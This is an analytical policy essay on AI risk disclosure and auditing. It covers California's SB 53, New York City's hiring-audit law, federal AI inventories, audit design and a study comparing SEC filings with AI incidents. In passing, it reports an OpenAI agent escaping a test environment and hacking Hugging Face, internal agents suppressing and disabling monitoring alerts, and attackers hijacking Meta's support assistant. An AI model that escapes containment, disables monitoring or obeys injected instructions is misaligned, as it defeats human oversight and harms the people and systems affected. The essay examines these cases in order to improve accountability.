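Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, and only large developers are liable for it. Smaller frontier developers also have duties under the act, but it sets no fine for breaching them.

A large developer can be fined for a missing document, an unreported incident, a breach of its own framework, or a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. It has a defence if the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. This protects honest mistakes, which is sensible when the tests are so uncertain, but it could also protect a developer that reasonably relied on a weak test.

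SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for these companies. For the invented developer, with $2 billion in annual revenue, it is 0.05% of that revenue, while a 3% fine under the EU's rules would be $60 million. SB 53 does not explain how to count violations, so a court might treat a report that stays misleading for a year as one violation or as many.

Officials will often rely on employees to learn that a published statement is false. SB 53 protects staff who work on the most serious risks if they report a danger or a violation to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. METR points out that a provision in the Illinois law protects good-faith disclosure of violations but doesn't name who may receive it, so the provision may also protect employees who go to the press.

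### The first year of enforcement

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The Midas Project argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told *Fortune* (2026) that the alleged violation was especially embarrassing because SB 53 demands so little. The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. No penalty had become public by early December.

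In November California sued OpenAI, though apparently not under SB 53. The case concerns an incident in July, when an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta began investigating OpenAI after the attack and now calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes two main allegations: that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance, and that its promises about safety and security are deceptive. The article mentions no claim under SB 53.

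The suit is therefore partly about what OpenAI told the public, but it does not appear to rest on the new duties to publish. That may be because a break-in that injured nobody is not a critical safety incident, or because the model was below the compute threshold. Another possible reason is that Bonta wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, which could be worth far more than $1 million per violation.

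Outsiders can't easily tell how well companies complied in the first year, because they can check whether a framework exists but not whether a company reported its incidents. The first annual reports on incidents and on complaints from employees are not due until 2027. These reports will be anonymised, so readers may learn the number of incidents but not whether they all happened at one company.

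### When a company's disclosures become evidence against it

Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosures to argue that the company's safety promises were deceptive. According to Boone, it cites OpenAI's October report that agents the company used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. It also cites research OpenAI published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise.

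Developers have reason to worry that the documents they must publish will be used in court to challenge their advertising, public promises or investor filings. SB 53 has no clause that keeps these documents out of other lawsuits, and it expressly leaves existing legal remedies in place. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to run fewer tests, or to describe them too vaguely to contradict its marketing.

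But exposing contradictions is one of the main reasons to have a public record. If a developer reports that it has not studied emotional dependence and also advertises its assistant as safe for students, parents should be able to cite the report to challenge the advertisement. Legislators could preserve this use while reducing the legal risk of honest reporting. They could bar courts from treating an honest "not tested" as proof of carelessness on its own, but still allow it as evidence that a safety claim was false.

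### Detailed rules or frameworks that developers write

In their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend California's decision to let companies design their own risk management, arguing that the companies have much of the technical expertise. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes a similar case, arguing that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. For example, if a law had named the DNA-design test that Anthropic now plans to drop, developers would have to keep running it.

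The drawback is that developers choose the promises they can be fined for breaking. Suppose one developer's framework promises a trial with 160 people before every major release. If the developer tests only 100, it has broken its framework and could be fined. A second developer promises to "assess biological risks as appropriate" and tests 40 people. It has probably complied, although its evidence is much weaker. The first developer has a reason to copy the second unless buyers or officials reward its ambition.

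More specific rules make shortfalls easier to see. The Code of Practice recommends that evaluators get at least 20 business days with a model before release, while SB 53 has no such figure. METR had ten working days with Claude Opus 5.5, which readers can compare with the Code's 20, although the Code's figure is only a recommendation and other evaluators may have had longer.

New York requires more detailed frameworks than California, and its new office can write further rules without waiting for the legislature. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed its frameworks must be. They consider SB 53 a critical first step, but want the state to become better able to evaluate models and to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Some contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the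 state office that receives the reports, so they know the subject well but also have a stake in it.

California could standardise the reporting and leave the choice of tests to developers. For each kind of catastrophic risk, a developer would state whether it had tested for the risk and, if so, fill in a template like Kaur's. This form would still work after the tests changed. Legislators are already considering further changes, including AB 1, an audit bill introduced on 7 December, which Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed in *RTFB*.

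### Models below the compute threshold

All of California's duties to publish depend on a threshold of 10^26 operations, which also appeared in a 2023 executive order by President Biden. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier.

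Anthropic is still a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, even one model above the threshold. But most of SB 53's duties apply model by model:

| Provision | Model above 10^26 | The same company's model below it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Must cover it | Need not cover it |
| Transparency report at release | Required | Voluntary |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Required | Encouraged |
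| Ban on false statements about catastrophic risk | Applies | Probably does not apply |
| Protection for staff who report a catastrophic danger | Applies | Applies |

Most of the year's Claude releases belong in the right-hand column. Anthropic still published long system cards for at least some of its models, so readers may have lost little so far. But under SB 53, the company could publish two pages, or nothing, for its next model below the threshold. A company with no model above the threshold has no duties under the act, regardless of its revenue or how dangerous its models are.

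Different ways of counting do not explain the gap. SB 53 counts compute from reinforcement learning and other later training as well as the original run. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, relays Anthropic's clarification that its figure also includes reinforcement learning. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov guesses that the Fable and Mythos models are above the threshold and several Opus models are below it.

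Because the count includes earlier training, a series of small updates can push a model over the threshold. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 2 × 10^25 on later training, the total is 9 × 10^25 and the model is not covered. Another update of 2 × 10^25 brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, and the updated model is covered. But SB 53 does not mention the computing power used to generate training data with another model, so a developer might use a very large model to teach a smaller one that stays below the threshold.

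Better training methods will move more models below the law's compute threshold. Nesov estimates that methods new in 2026 give roughly a threefold gain in efficiency. A model that once needed 3 × 10^26 operations would then need 10^26 and fall just outside the law, which covers only models that exceed that figure.

Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the training-compute threshold to 10^25 FLOPs, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that relying on 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. This is plausible, but McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic does not have other companies' training figures.

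Lowering the threshold tenfold would cover many more models now, but two further threefold gains in training efficiency would cancel most of the effect. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic considers its own training unusually efficient. The added work may still be modest for Anthropic, which already publishes much of what the law would require, and greater for rivals that publish less.

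Kaplan prefers not to rely on any single measure. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan proposes looking at what finished models can do, whether they can escape monitoring, and how much of the work of developing new models is done by AI.

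Basing the duty to publish on a model's capabilities would be closer to what matters, but capabilities are a poor trigger. A developer learns of them only by testing, so one that tested less would have fewer duties. However, a developer can estimate how much computing power it will use before training begins.

A simpler solution is to apply the duties to every general-purpose model that a large frontier developer releases. The report for a small, weak model could be a page long. The compute threshold would still determine which companies are covered, so it would have to fall as training became more efficient.

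By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions. It must consider, among other criteria, whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. They usually can't now, because companies keep their training compute secret. According to McCandlish, outsiders have generally overestimated Anthropic's. A reader who finds no transparency report for a new model cannot tell whether the developer broke the law or had no duty to publish. The state could solve this by requiring large developers to declare, with every release, whether the model is above the threshold.

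## Auditing disclosures: checking that they are complete, true and sufficient

Companies and agencies write most risk disclosures about their own systems, and often nobody else checks them. An auditor can ask three questions about a disclosure. Is every required item there? Is each statement true? Does the evidence support the conclusion about risk? This table applies them to the invented chat assistant:

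| Question | What the auditor could do | Access needed | What a pass does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it complete? | Compare the form with the required items and with a list of every test the developer ran | The form and internal records of tests | That any answer is true |
| Is it true? | Recount the 12 insulting replies and check the results of the 40 trial participants | Raw data, logs and the staff who ran the tests | That the tests could have found the harm |
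| Is it sufficient? | Work out whether a 40-person trial could have detected useful help with weapons, and run a better test if not | The test methods, the system itself, expertise and time | That the system is safe, or that the conclusion will hold after an update |

Completeness is hard to check from the published form alone. An auditor can spot a blank field, but not a trial that the developer ran and left out. To find an omitted trial, the auditor needs internal records, ideally ones that the safety team does not control, such as invoices or computing logs.

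A true statement can still mislead. The developer could write that a controlled trial found no statistically significant benefit to novices, and an auditor who checked the participants' results would confirm it. But an auditor who asked whether the evidence was sufficient would object that the trial was too small.

A disclosure can pass all three checks even when it reports serious harm. If a developer shows with good evidence that its assistant makes one student in 50 dependent on it, the auditor should approve the disclosure, but parents should avoid the assistant.

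### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023. According to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices.

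The term "bias audit" is confusing here because the audit produces a disclosure instead of checking one. An independent auditor calculates how the tool treats people of different sexes and races, and the employer posts a summary. Researchers and state officials later checked these disclosures.

The main figure in each summary is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

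US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might break others.

Missing data can change the result. Suppose another 20 applicants did not state their sex and were left out of the published ratio of 0.8. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40/120, and their impact ratio would fall to 0.67. If the tool advanced them all, the rate would be 60/120 and the ratio would be 1.

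Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits that employers, vendors and auditors had published by early November 2024. In 83% of them, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Where the number of applicants with missing data was available, the researchers recalculated each impact ratio as if all of them belonged to the group being assessed, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. This is close to a worst case. If the applicants with missing data had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure would be 28%.

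The audits had problems with completeness, truth and sufficiency. Employers must disclose when they first used a tool, but Gerchick and colleagues could not find that date for 86% of the audits. More than half the audits had at least one impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor compares every group with the one that has the highest selection rate. Some auditors used invented test data instead of data from real applicants, and at least one produced scores with a random number generator, which can't measure how the tool treats people.

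Even a correct audit may be insufficient. The rules let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that uses little or no data from its own hiring. Employers also set different pass marks, and a tool that treats groups equally at one pass mark may not do so at another.

Some companies claimed far more than the audits could support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor published whether each tool had "passed" its standards, even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published case in which this auditor had failed a tool.

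### Why a missing audit was not proof of a breach

Most employers posted neither an audit nor a notice to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues trained 155 students to search employers' websites as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Of the 391 employers sampled, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Of the 267 with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

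These findings do not show that about 95% of the employers were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software, and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, much as federal agencies decide whether AI is a "principal basis" for a decision.

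Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance": outsiders can count the employers that complied but not those that failed to. They list seven possible reasons for finding nothing. The second column here is a reading of the law's requirements:

| Possible reason | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer does not use such a tool | No |
| It does not know about the law | Yes, if the law covers its tool |
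| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking or waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but chose not to post it | Yes, if it uses the tool |
| It sends notices by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It posted the documents where they are hard to find | Probably, since the posting must be clear and conspicuous |

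The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City.

There is some evidence that employers withheld unfavourable audits. In interviews for a related study, several auditors said that clients had paid for audits of tools the law covered and then declined to post the results. Withholding an audit can make commercial sense because the fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year if one violation continues all year, whereas a low impact ratio could help rejected applicants win much more in a discrimination case.

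Withholding audits would also explain why only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8, even though auditors thought that many, and perhaps most, tools on the market fell below that figure. This is plausible but unproven, because nobody outside these companies has seen the missing audits. In the later collection by Gerchick and colleagues, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results are compatible because one audit can contain dozens of ratios.

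Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive of audits. This would save researchers hundreds of hours of searching and stop employers from replacing an old audit with a new one at the same web address, as some have done. But an archive would not show which employers should have filed an audit and did not. To identify them, the city could require every large employer to declare one of three things: that it uses no such tool, that it uses one the law does not cover (with reasons), or that it uses a covered tool and has filed the audit. A false declaration would be a clear breach, whereas a missing audit may not be.

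### The state's review of the city

The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025 and found it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, while the comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's complaint line never reached DCWP.

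Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was advised to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Their firm, DCI Consulting Group, carries out bias audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

The 32 companies came from lists of employers known to have posted audits. The review could therefore find bad audits but not missing ones, and missing audits may be the larger problem.

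DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had identified. The first two steps would have been the most useful for finding employers that had posted nothing.

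Enforcement may become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that DCWP has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff, and that its early focus includes algorithmic decision-making. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

### Measuring agreement between auditors

The city and the comptroller examined the same documents and got very different results. Before relying on an audit, a reader would want to know how likely another auditor is to reach the same answers. The obvious measure is the share of items on which two auditors agree, but it can overstate how reliable their answers are when most of them are yes.

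Suppose two auditors separately check the same 100 items in a developer's disclosure:

| | Auditor B: yes | Auditor B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor A: yes | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| Auditor A: no | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| **Total** | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The two auditors agree on 90 items, but they would agree on many of them by chance. If each said yes to a random 85% of items, both would say yes to 0.85 × 0.85, or 72.25%, and both would say no to 0.15 × 0.15, or 2.25%. In total, they would agree on 74.5% of items.

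Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The 0.61 is a fairer measure than the 90% because readers care most about failures. Both auditors said no to only ten of the 20 items that at least one of them said no to.

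The problem is worse if failures are rarer. Suppose each auditor says yes to 95 of 100 items, and they never say no to the same item. They still agree on 90 items, but kappa is slightly below zero.

The published accounts don't give enough detail to calculate kappa for New York. But if the comptroller's 17 potential problems were at 17 different companies, including the one where the city found a problem, the city and the comptroller would have agreed on 16 of the 32 companies, and kappa would be about 0.06, barely better than chance.

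A low kappa often means that the rule for scoring a yes is vague. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, two researchers score each answer and settle disagreements by discussion. Publishing kappa from before the discussion would show which questions need clearer rules. A high kappa does not show that the answers are right, since two auditors with the same training may make the same mistakes.

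### What inspectors found in federal AI records

Inspectors general are watchdogs inside US government agencies who work independently of management. They can question staff and obtain internal records, so they can check things that the students in New York could not. Two of them published findings about AI in September 2026.

The inspector general for the tax service, the IRS, looked at how staff had checked the data behind AI uses. Officials said they had done the checks, but Bracken (2026) reports that only one of five cases had documents describing the testing procedures and the other four had no testing documentation (*Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*).

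The staff may have tested all five systems thoroughly, but because records are missing, an auditor cannot confirm this or judge whether the tests were good enough. Five cases are too few to estimate how common the problem is across the IRS. IRS managers accepted that better documentation would probably improve their decisions about risk, but they had not made it a priority.

*IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in some cases the IRS had not yet assessed the risks. The agency gave November 2026, seven months after the White House deadline, as the date for completing impact assessments of the high-impact uses it had already deployed. The IRS's own policy calls for independent reviews of all high-impact uses, which gives future auditors a clear standard to check against.

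The list of uses was also incomplete. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the IRS had 126 active AI uses in June 2025. The public could see at most 61 of them, because the other 65 were too sensitive to publish or were exempt research projects. Those omissions were allowed, but GAO also found that several AI tools for building criminal cases were missing from the IRS's own inventory, according to Accounting Today's *IRS AI projects fall by the wayside due to staff cuts*.

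The Small Business Administration (SBA) had a worse record. MeriTalk's *SBA falls short on mandated AI disclosure GAO warns* reports that the agency published no AI inventory from 2021 to 2024. Its first inventory, in March 2026, listed seven uses. GAO recommended that the SBA set up procedures for meeting the reporting requirements.

The SBA's inspector general then found that the list omitted a pilot project meant to detect fraud in pandemic relief loans. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that managers said the project was not high-impact, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general believed it was high-impact. The managers could argue that a person would investigate each flagged loan before acting, but they had not publicly disclosed the project or their reasons. The agency agreed to all six of the inspector general's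 recommendations, which include a process for recording every AI use and a better way to identify high-impact uses.

State auditors criticised New York City's government in 2026 for a similar weakness, its reliance on city agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State New York (2026). Auditors can look for unreported tools in contracts, invoices and software licences, which show what an agency has bought.

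### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois will be the first US state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies.

According to the law firm Cooley, the auditor must:

- judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the law
- assess its internal controls and governance
- identify any material departures from the law's requirements
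- recommend improvements where appropriate.

The auditor must have suitable expertise and be free of specified conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a short overview of the findings and a redacted copy, and send the report itself to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

Mandatory audits will be a real improvement on California's current law, under which nobody has to check a developer's statements. The auditor can examine internal records to check whether the developer followed its own framework. But a compliance audit mainly tests whether a disclosure is complete and true, not whether it is sufficient, so a developer with a vague framework could pass the audit with weak evidence. The auditor can point this out in its required recommendations.

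The audits will also miss many harms that matter to ordinary users, because the Illinois law, like California's, focuses on catastrophic risks. An auditor would have no reason to ask whether the invented assistant makes students dependent.

Cooley warns companies that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. It suggests they review the role of legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers out of court. Companies have a legitimate interest in confidential legal advice. But if a company could run a private audit first and fix only what the official auditor was likely to notice, the published report would be less informative.

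### Levels of assurance

"Audited" can mean anything from a week of testing to a full investigation of a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation, including its computing hardware, security and decisions about safety. At level 4, they can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important.

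Level 1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. They want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon, where auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's word. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so no auditor can currently firmly assure the public that a developer is not hiding something. The paper has more than 40 authors, some of whom work at organisations that assess AI models and would benefit from more demand for audits.

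Two other features of the proposal would fill gaps in the Illinois law. It covers social harms, such as addiction to AI, as well as weapons and cyberattacks. It would also attach conditions to each finding, so that the finding lapses when the conditions no longer hold. For example, if an auditor had approved Anthropic's protections against biological weapons on the condition that the filters run everywhere, an automatic check could have withdrawn the approval for the feedback platforms on the day someone switched the filters off, instead of leaving it in place for eleven months.

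Readers also need to know how each audit was done. In 2025, Staufer and colleagues proposed "audit cards" to report this. An audit card covers six subjects: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, what methods they used, what access and resources they had, what protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. The researchers found that most existing evaluation reports left out important information, such as conflicts of interest and the type of access.

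METR's summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 already contains much of what an audit card would, including the limits on METR's access and Anthropic's right to edit the text. A standard card would always put these facts in the same place, where readers could find them before reading the results. Readers would then be less likely to mistake a weak audit for a strong one, though the card would not improve the audit itself.

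### California's proposal for auditors inside companies

On 7 December 2026, Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would rewrite California's SB 53. According to Mowshowitz, the bill would add "embedded evaluators" and stronger enforcement, lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, and count recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, as a catastrophic risk. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes the evaluators as independent safety auditors stationed inside the companies.

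The bill is at an early stage and may change a lot. Mowshowitz expects legislators to fix some technical problems. Its formal sponsors include the state's Department of Justice and Attorney General Rob Bonta, and some OpenAI employees have also spoken in favour of it.

An evaluator who works inside the company could see decisions as they happen and, if staff cancelled an awkward test, could ask about it that week. An annual auditor might arrive months later and would have to reconstruct what happened from records that may not exist, like those at the IRS.

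Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may start to see problems as the staff do, or hope to work for the company. Rotating evaluators regularly would help, as would barring them from taking a job at the company soon after they leave the post. They could also miss slow changes that an outsider would notice, so the state might still want an annual audit by someone else.

### Objections to audits

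Critics of audits often point out that an auditor has a reason to be lenient if the company being audited chooses and pays it. Local Law 144 requires auditors to have no financial stake in the employer or the result, but the employer still hires them and can choose a different auditor the next year.

Other fields have had this problem, and there is good evidence that changing how auditors are paid helps. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were much less likely to falsely report that a factory had met the pollution limit. AI companies could pay into a similar fund, and a public body could assign the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend exploring other ways to pay auditors. They also recommend that auditors disclose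 their financial relationships and that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

Another objection is that nobody has agreed what a good AI audit involves. Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but those standards were not written for judging whether a model could help someone make a weapon. A precise rule is not enough either, since auditors in New York interpreted even the simple formula for the impact ratio in different ways.

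This is a good reason to be cautious about an auditor's overall verdict, but a weaker reason to delay audits. An auditor can already check how many people took part in a trial, whether the developer left out a test, and whether the filters were on. For harder questions, two auditors could assess the same evidence separately and publish their disagreements. Brundage and colleagues want a body to oversee auditors, with power to withdraw accreditation from those who do poor work. New York would have benefited from such a body, because for two years hardly anyone in government checked the quality of the bias audits.

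There may also be too few qualified auditors. Gerchick and colleagues identified only 11 auditors behind the 116 New York audits, and auditing frontier developers requires rarer skills, in subjects such as virology and computer security. Developers recruit from the same small group and can usually pay more. Strict independence rules would shrink the group further by excluding people who have recently worked for a developer.

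For frontier models, the shortage of auditors is probably manageable at first because the laws cover few companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors combine specialists from several organisations when no single organisation has all the skills needed. A yearly audit requirement, like the one in Illinois, would also give people a reason to train as auditors. The shortage would be much harder to overcome if every deployer needed a full audit.

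Cost matters less for large developers than for their customers. If a thorough audit cost $5 million, that would be 1% of annual revenue for a developer earning $500 million, and 0.25% for the hypothetical developer earning $2 billion. The tutoring company could not afford such an audit. It could rely on the developer's audit of the assistant and pay someone to check only the facts it publishes about its own students.

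Employers in New York saved money by pooling their data for a shared audit, but applicants who read the result often could not tell how the tool had treated people who applied to a particular employer.

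## Whether disclosures name the harms that later occur, and whether they change conduct

An auditor can confirm that a developer described its tests accurately, but researchers can tell whether it warned of the right harms only by comparing what it published with what later went wrong. Companies' reports to US investors suit this comparison because they are compulsory, regular and dated, and a company can be liable for misleading statements in them.

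A company may correctly disclose a risk and still not prevent the harm. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, describe a case at Meta. In January 2026 the company told investors about possible "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents". In April hackers got its AI support assistant to link other people's Instagram accounts to new email addresses, and took over the accounts. Accurate disclosures therefore do not show that companies act on the risks they name.

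### Material to investors, or to the people harmed

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, requires listed companies to describe their material risks. This requirement is based on financial materiality, meaning that a risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the company's shares. Impact materiality concerns effects on people, society and the environment, whether or not they cost the company anything. Under double materiality, a company has to report both.

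Suppose the invented assistant makes 2,000 students emotionally dependent, and the developer expects their complaints to cost it $1 million. With $2 billion in revenue, the developer could reasonably leave the risk out of a report to investors, but double materiality would probably require it to disclose the risk. If a regulator could fine the developer $60 million, the risk might become financially material too, although the harm to the students would be the same.

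People who think financial materiality is a sufficient standard for disclosure argue that harm to outsiders eventually costs the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost sales. If they are right, reports to investors should cover most of the harms that AI systems later cause.

The EU's sustainability reporting rules use double materiality, but none of their ten topics is specific to AI. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that includes AI companies, has drafted advice on covering AI in these reports. Its *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026) list mental health advice and companionship among high-risk applications, and suggest that companies consider what share of their revenue comes from such uses. The advice is voluntary, and the reporting standards behind it tell companies to leave out anything immaterial.

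### Matching 1,901 incidents with company filings

Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether AI harms do reach investors' reports:

1. They collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026.
2. They identified the companies that had provided or deployed each system, and gathered 18,229 filings from 328 of them that report to the SEC.
3. They used an AI model to sort the incidents, and the passages about AI risk in the filings, into the same 24 types of risk.
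4. For each incident, they checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk in the filings in force at the time, and whether it did so in its next annual or quarterly report. A special filing about the incident itself also counted.

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already disclosed a risk of that type. The same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Alphabet had not disclosed a risk of that type and did not do so in its next report.

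The researchers had filings from both before and after 1,901 of the incidents:

| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the incident and after it | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after it | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before it | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

The average combines very different disclosure rates across kinds of harm. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, which include security flaws, false information and unreliable performance, but for only 2% of social system harms (four of 169 incidents). Social system harms cover damage to the supply of public information, large-scale disinformation and surveillance, and the concentration of power.

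Discrimination, privacy and unsafe reliance on AI were in between, with 55% to 64% of incidents undisclosed. Unsafe reliance is the type closest to emotional dependence. Tesla disclosed it for its driver-assistance systems, but Alphabet, Meta and Snap said little about it for their chatbots.

Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a harm when someone can make them pay for it. The victim of a car crash can sue the manufacturer, but a reader who sees less independent news has no obvious claim against a search engine. The economists' unravelling argument does not apply to such cases, because investors have no reason to punish silence about a harm that costs the company nothing. The explanation is plausible but unproven. The researchers could see what companies disclosed but not what each incident cost them, so some companies may have left out expensive harms.

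A company does not necessarily break the law by failing to disclose a risk before it leads to an incident. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, but a company of its size can argue that few individual incidents matter to investors.

Companies rarely changed their reports after an incident. When they had not already disclosed that type of risk, they added it in 9% of cases. They reported the incident itself in 33 of the 1,901 cases. Many kept describing the risk as hypothetical, which can be illegal once it has happened. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors in this way about the misuse of user data.

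### Checks on the coding and the matching

The sorting appears reliable. The AI model and a human coder agreed with a kappa of 0.92 on a sample of 100 incidents and 0.89 on 100 passages from filings.

Many of the matches between disclosures and incidents are loose. Two AI models rechecked 94 of the incidents counted as disclosed in advance, and each found that the company's words described the harm in 89 of them. But almost half of these matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI. For example, the researchers matched false statements by Microsoft's Bing chatbot with the sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed". One model rated only 46 of the 94 passages as specific to the kind of system involved, and the other rated 51 as specific. If the sample is typical, companies had given a specific warning before only about 22% to 24% of the 1,901 incidents.

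A match on the type of risk also cannot show whether the company fairly described how likely or severe the harm was, or who would suffer it. For 365 of the 951 incidents with some disclosure, the company described only harm to itself, such as fines or lost revenue.

The researchers could also have missed relevant warnings. They searched for passages that mention AI, so they would not have found a general warning about defective products that also covered an AI system.

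The 2% disclosure rate for social harms depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the risks. With seven broad categories instead of 24, the share of social harms left undisclosed fell from 98% to 58%, while the share of all incidents left undisclosed fell only from 50% to 42%. The finer division makes more sense, because a warning that a chatbot may be inaccurate does not disclose the risk that a search engine may ruin newspapers. Under both divisions, social harms were disclosed less often than system failures.

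Another possibility is that the social harms happened mostly at companies that disclosed little about any type of risk. The researchers tested this by shuffling the risk types among each company's incidents within the same year, 1,000 times. If the type of harm made no difference, companies would have disclosed about 29% of social harms in advance, but they actually disclosed 1%. Dating the incidents differently barely changed the overall results.

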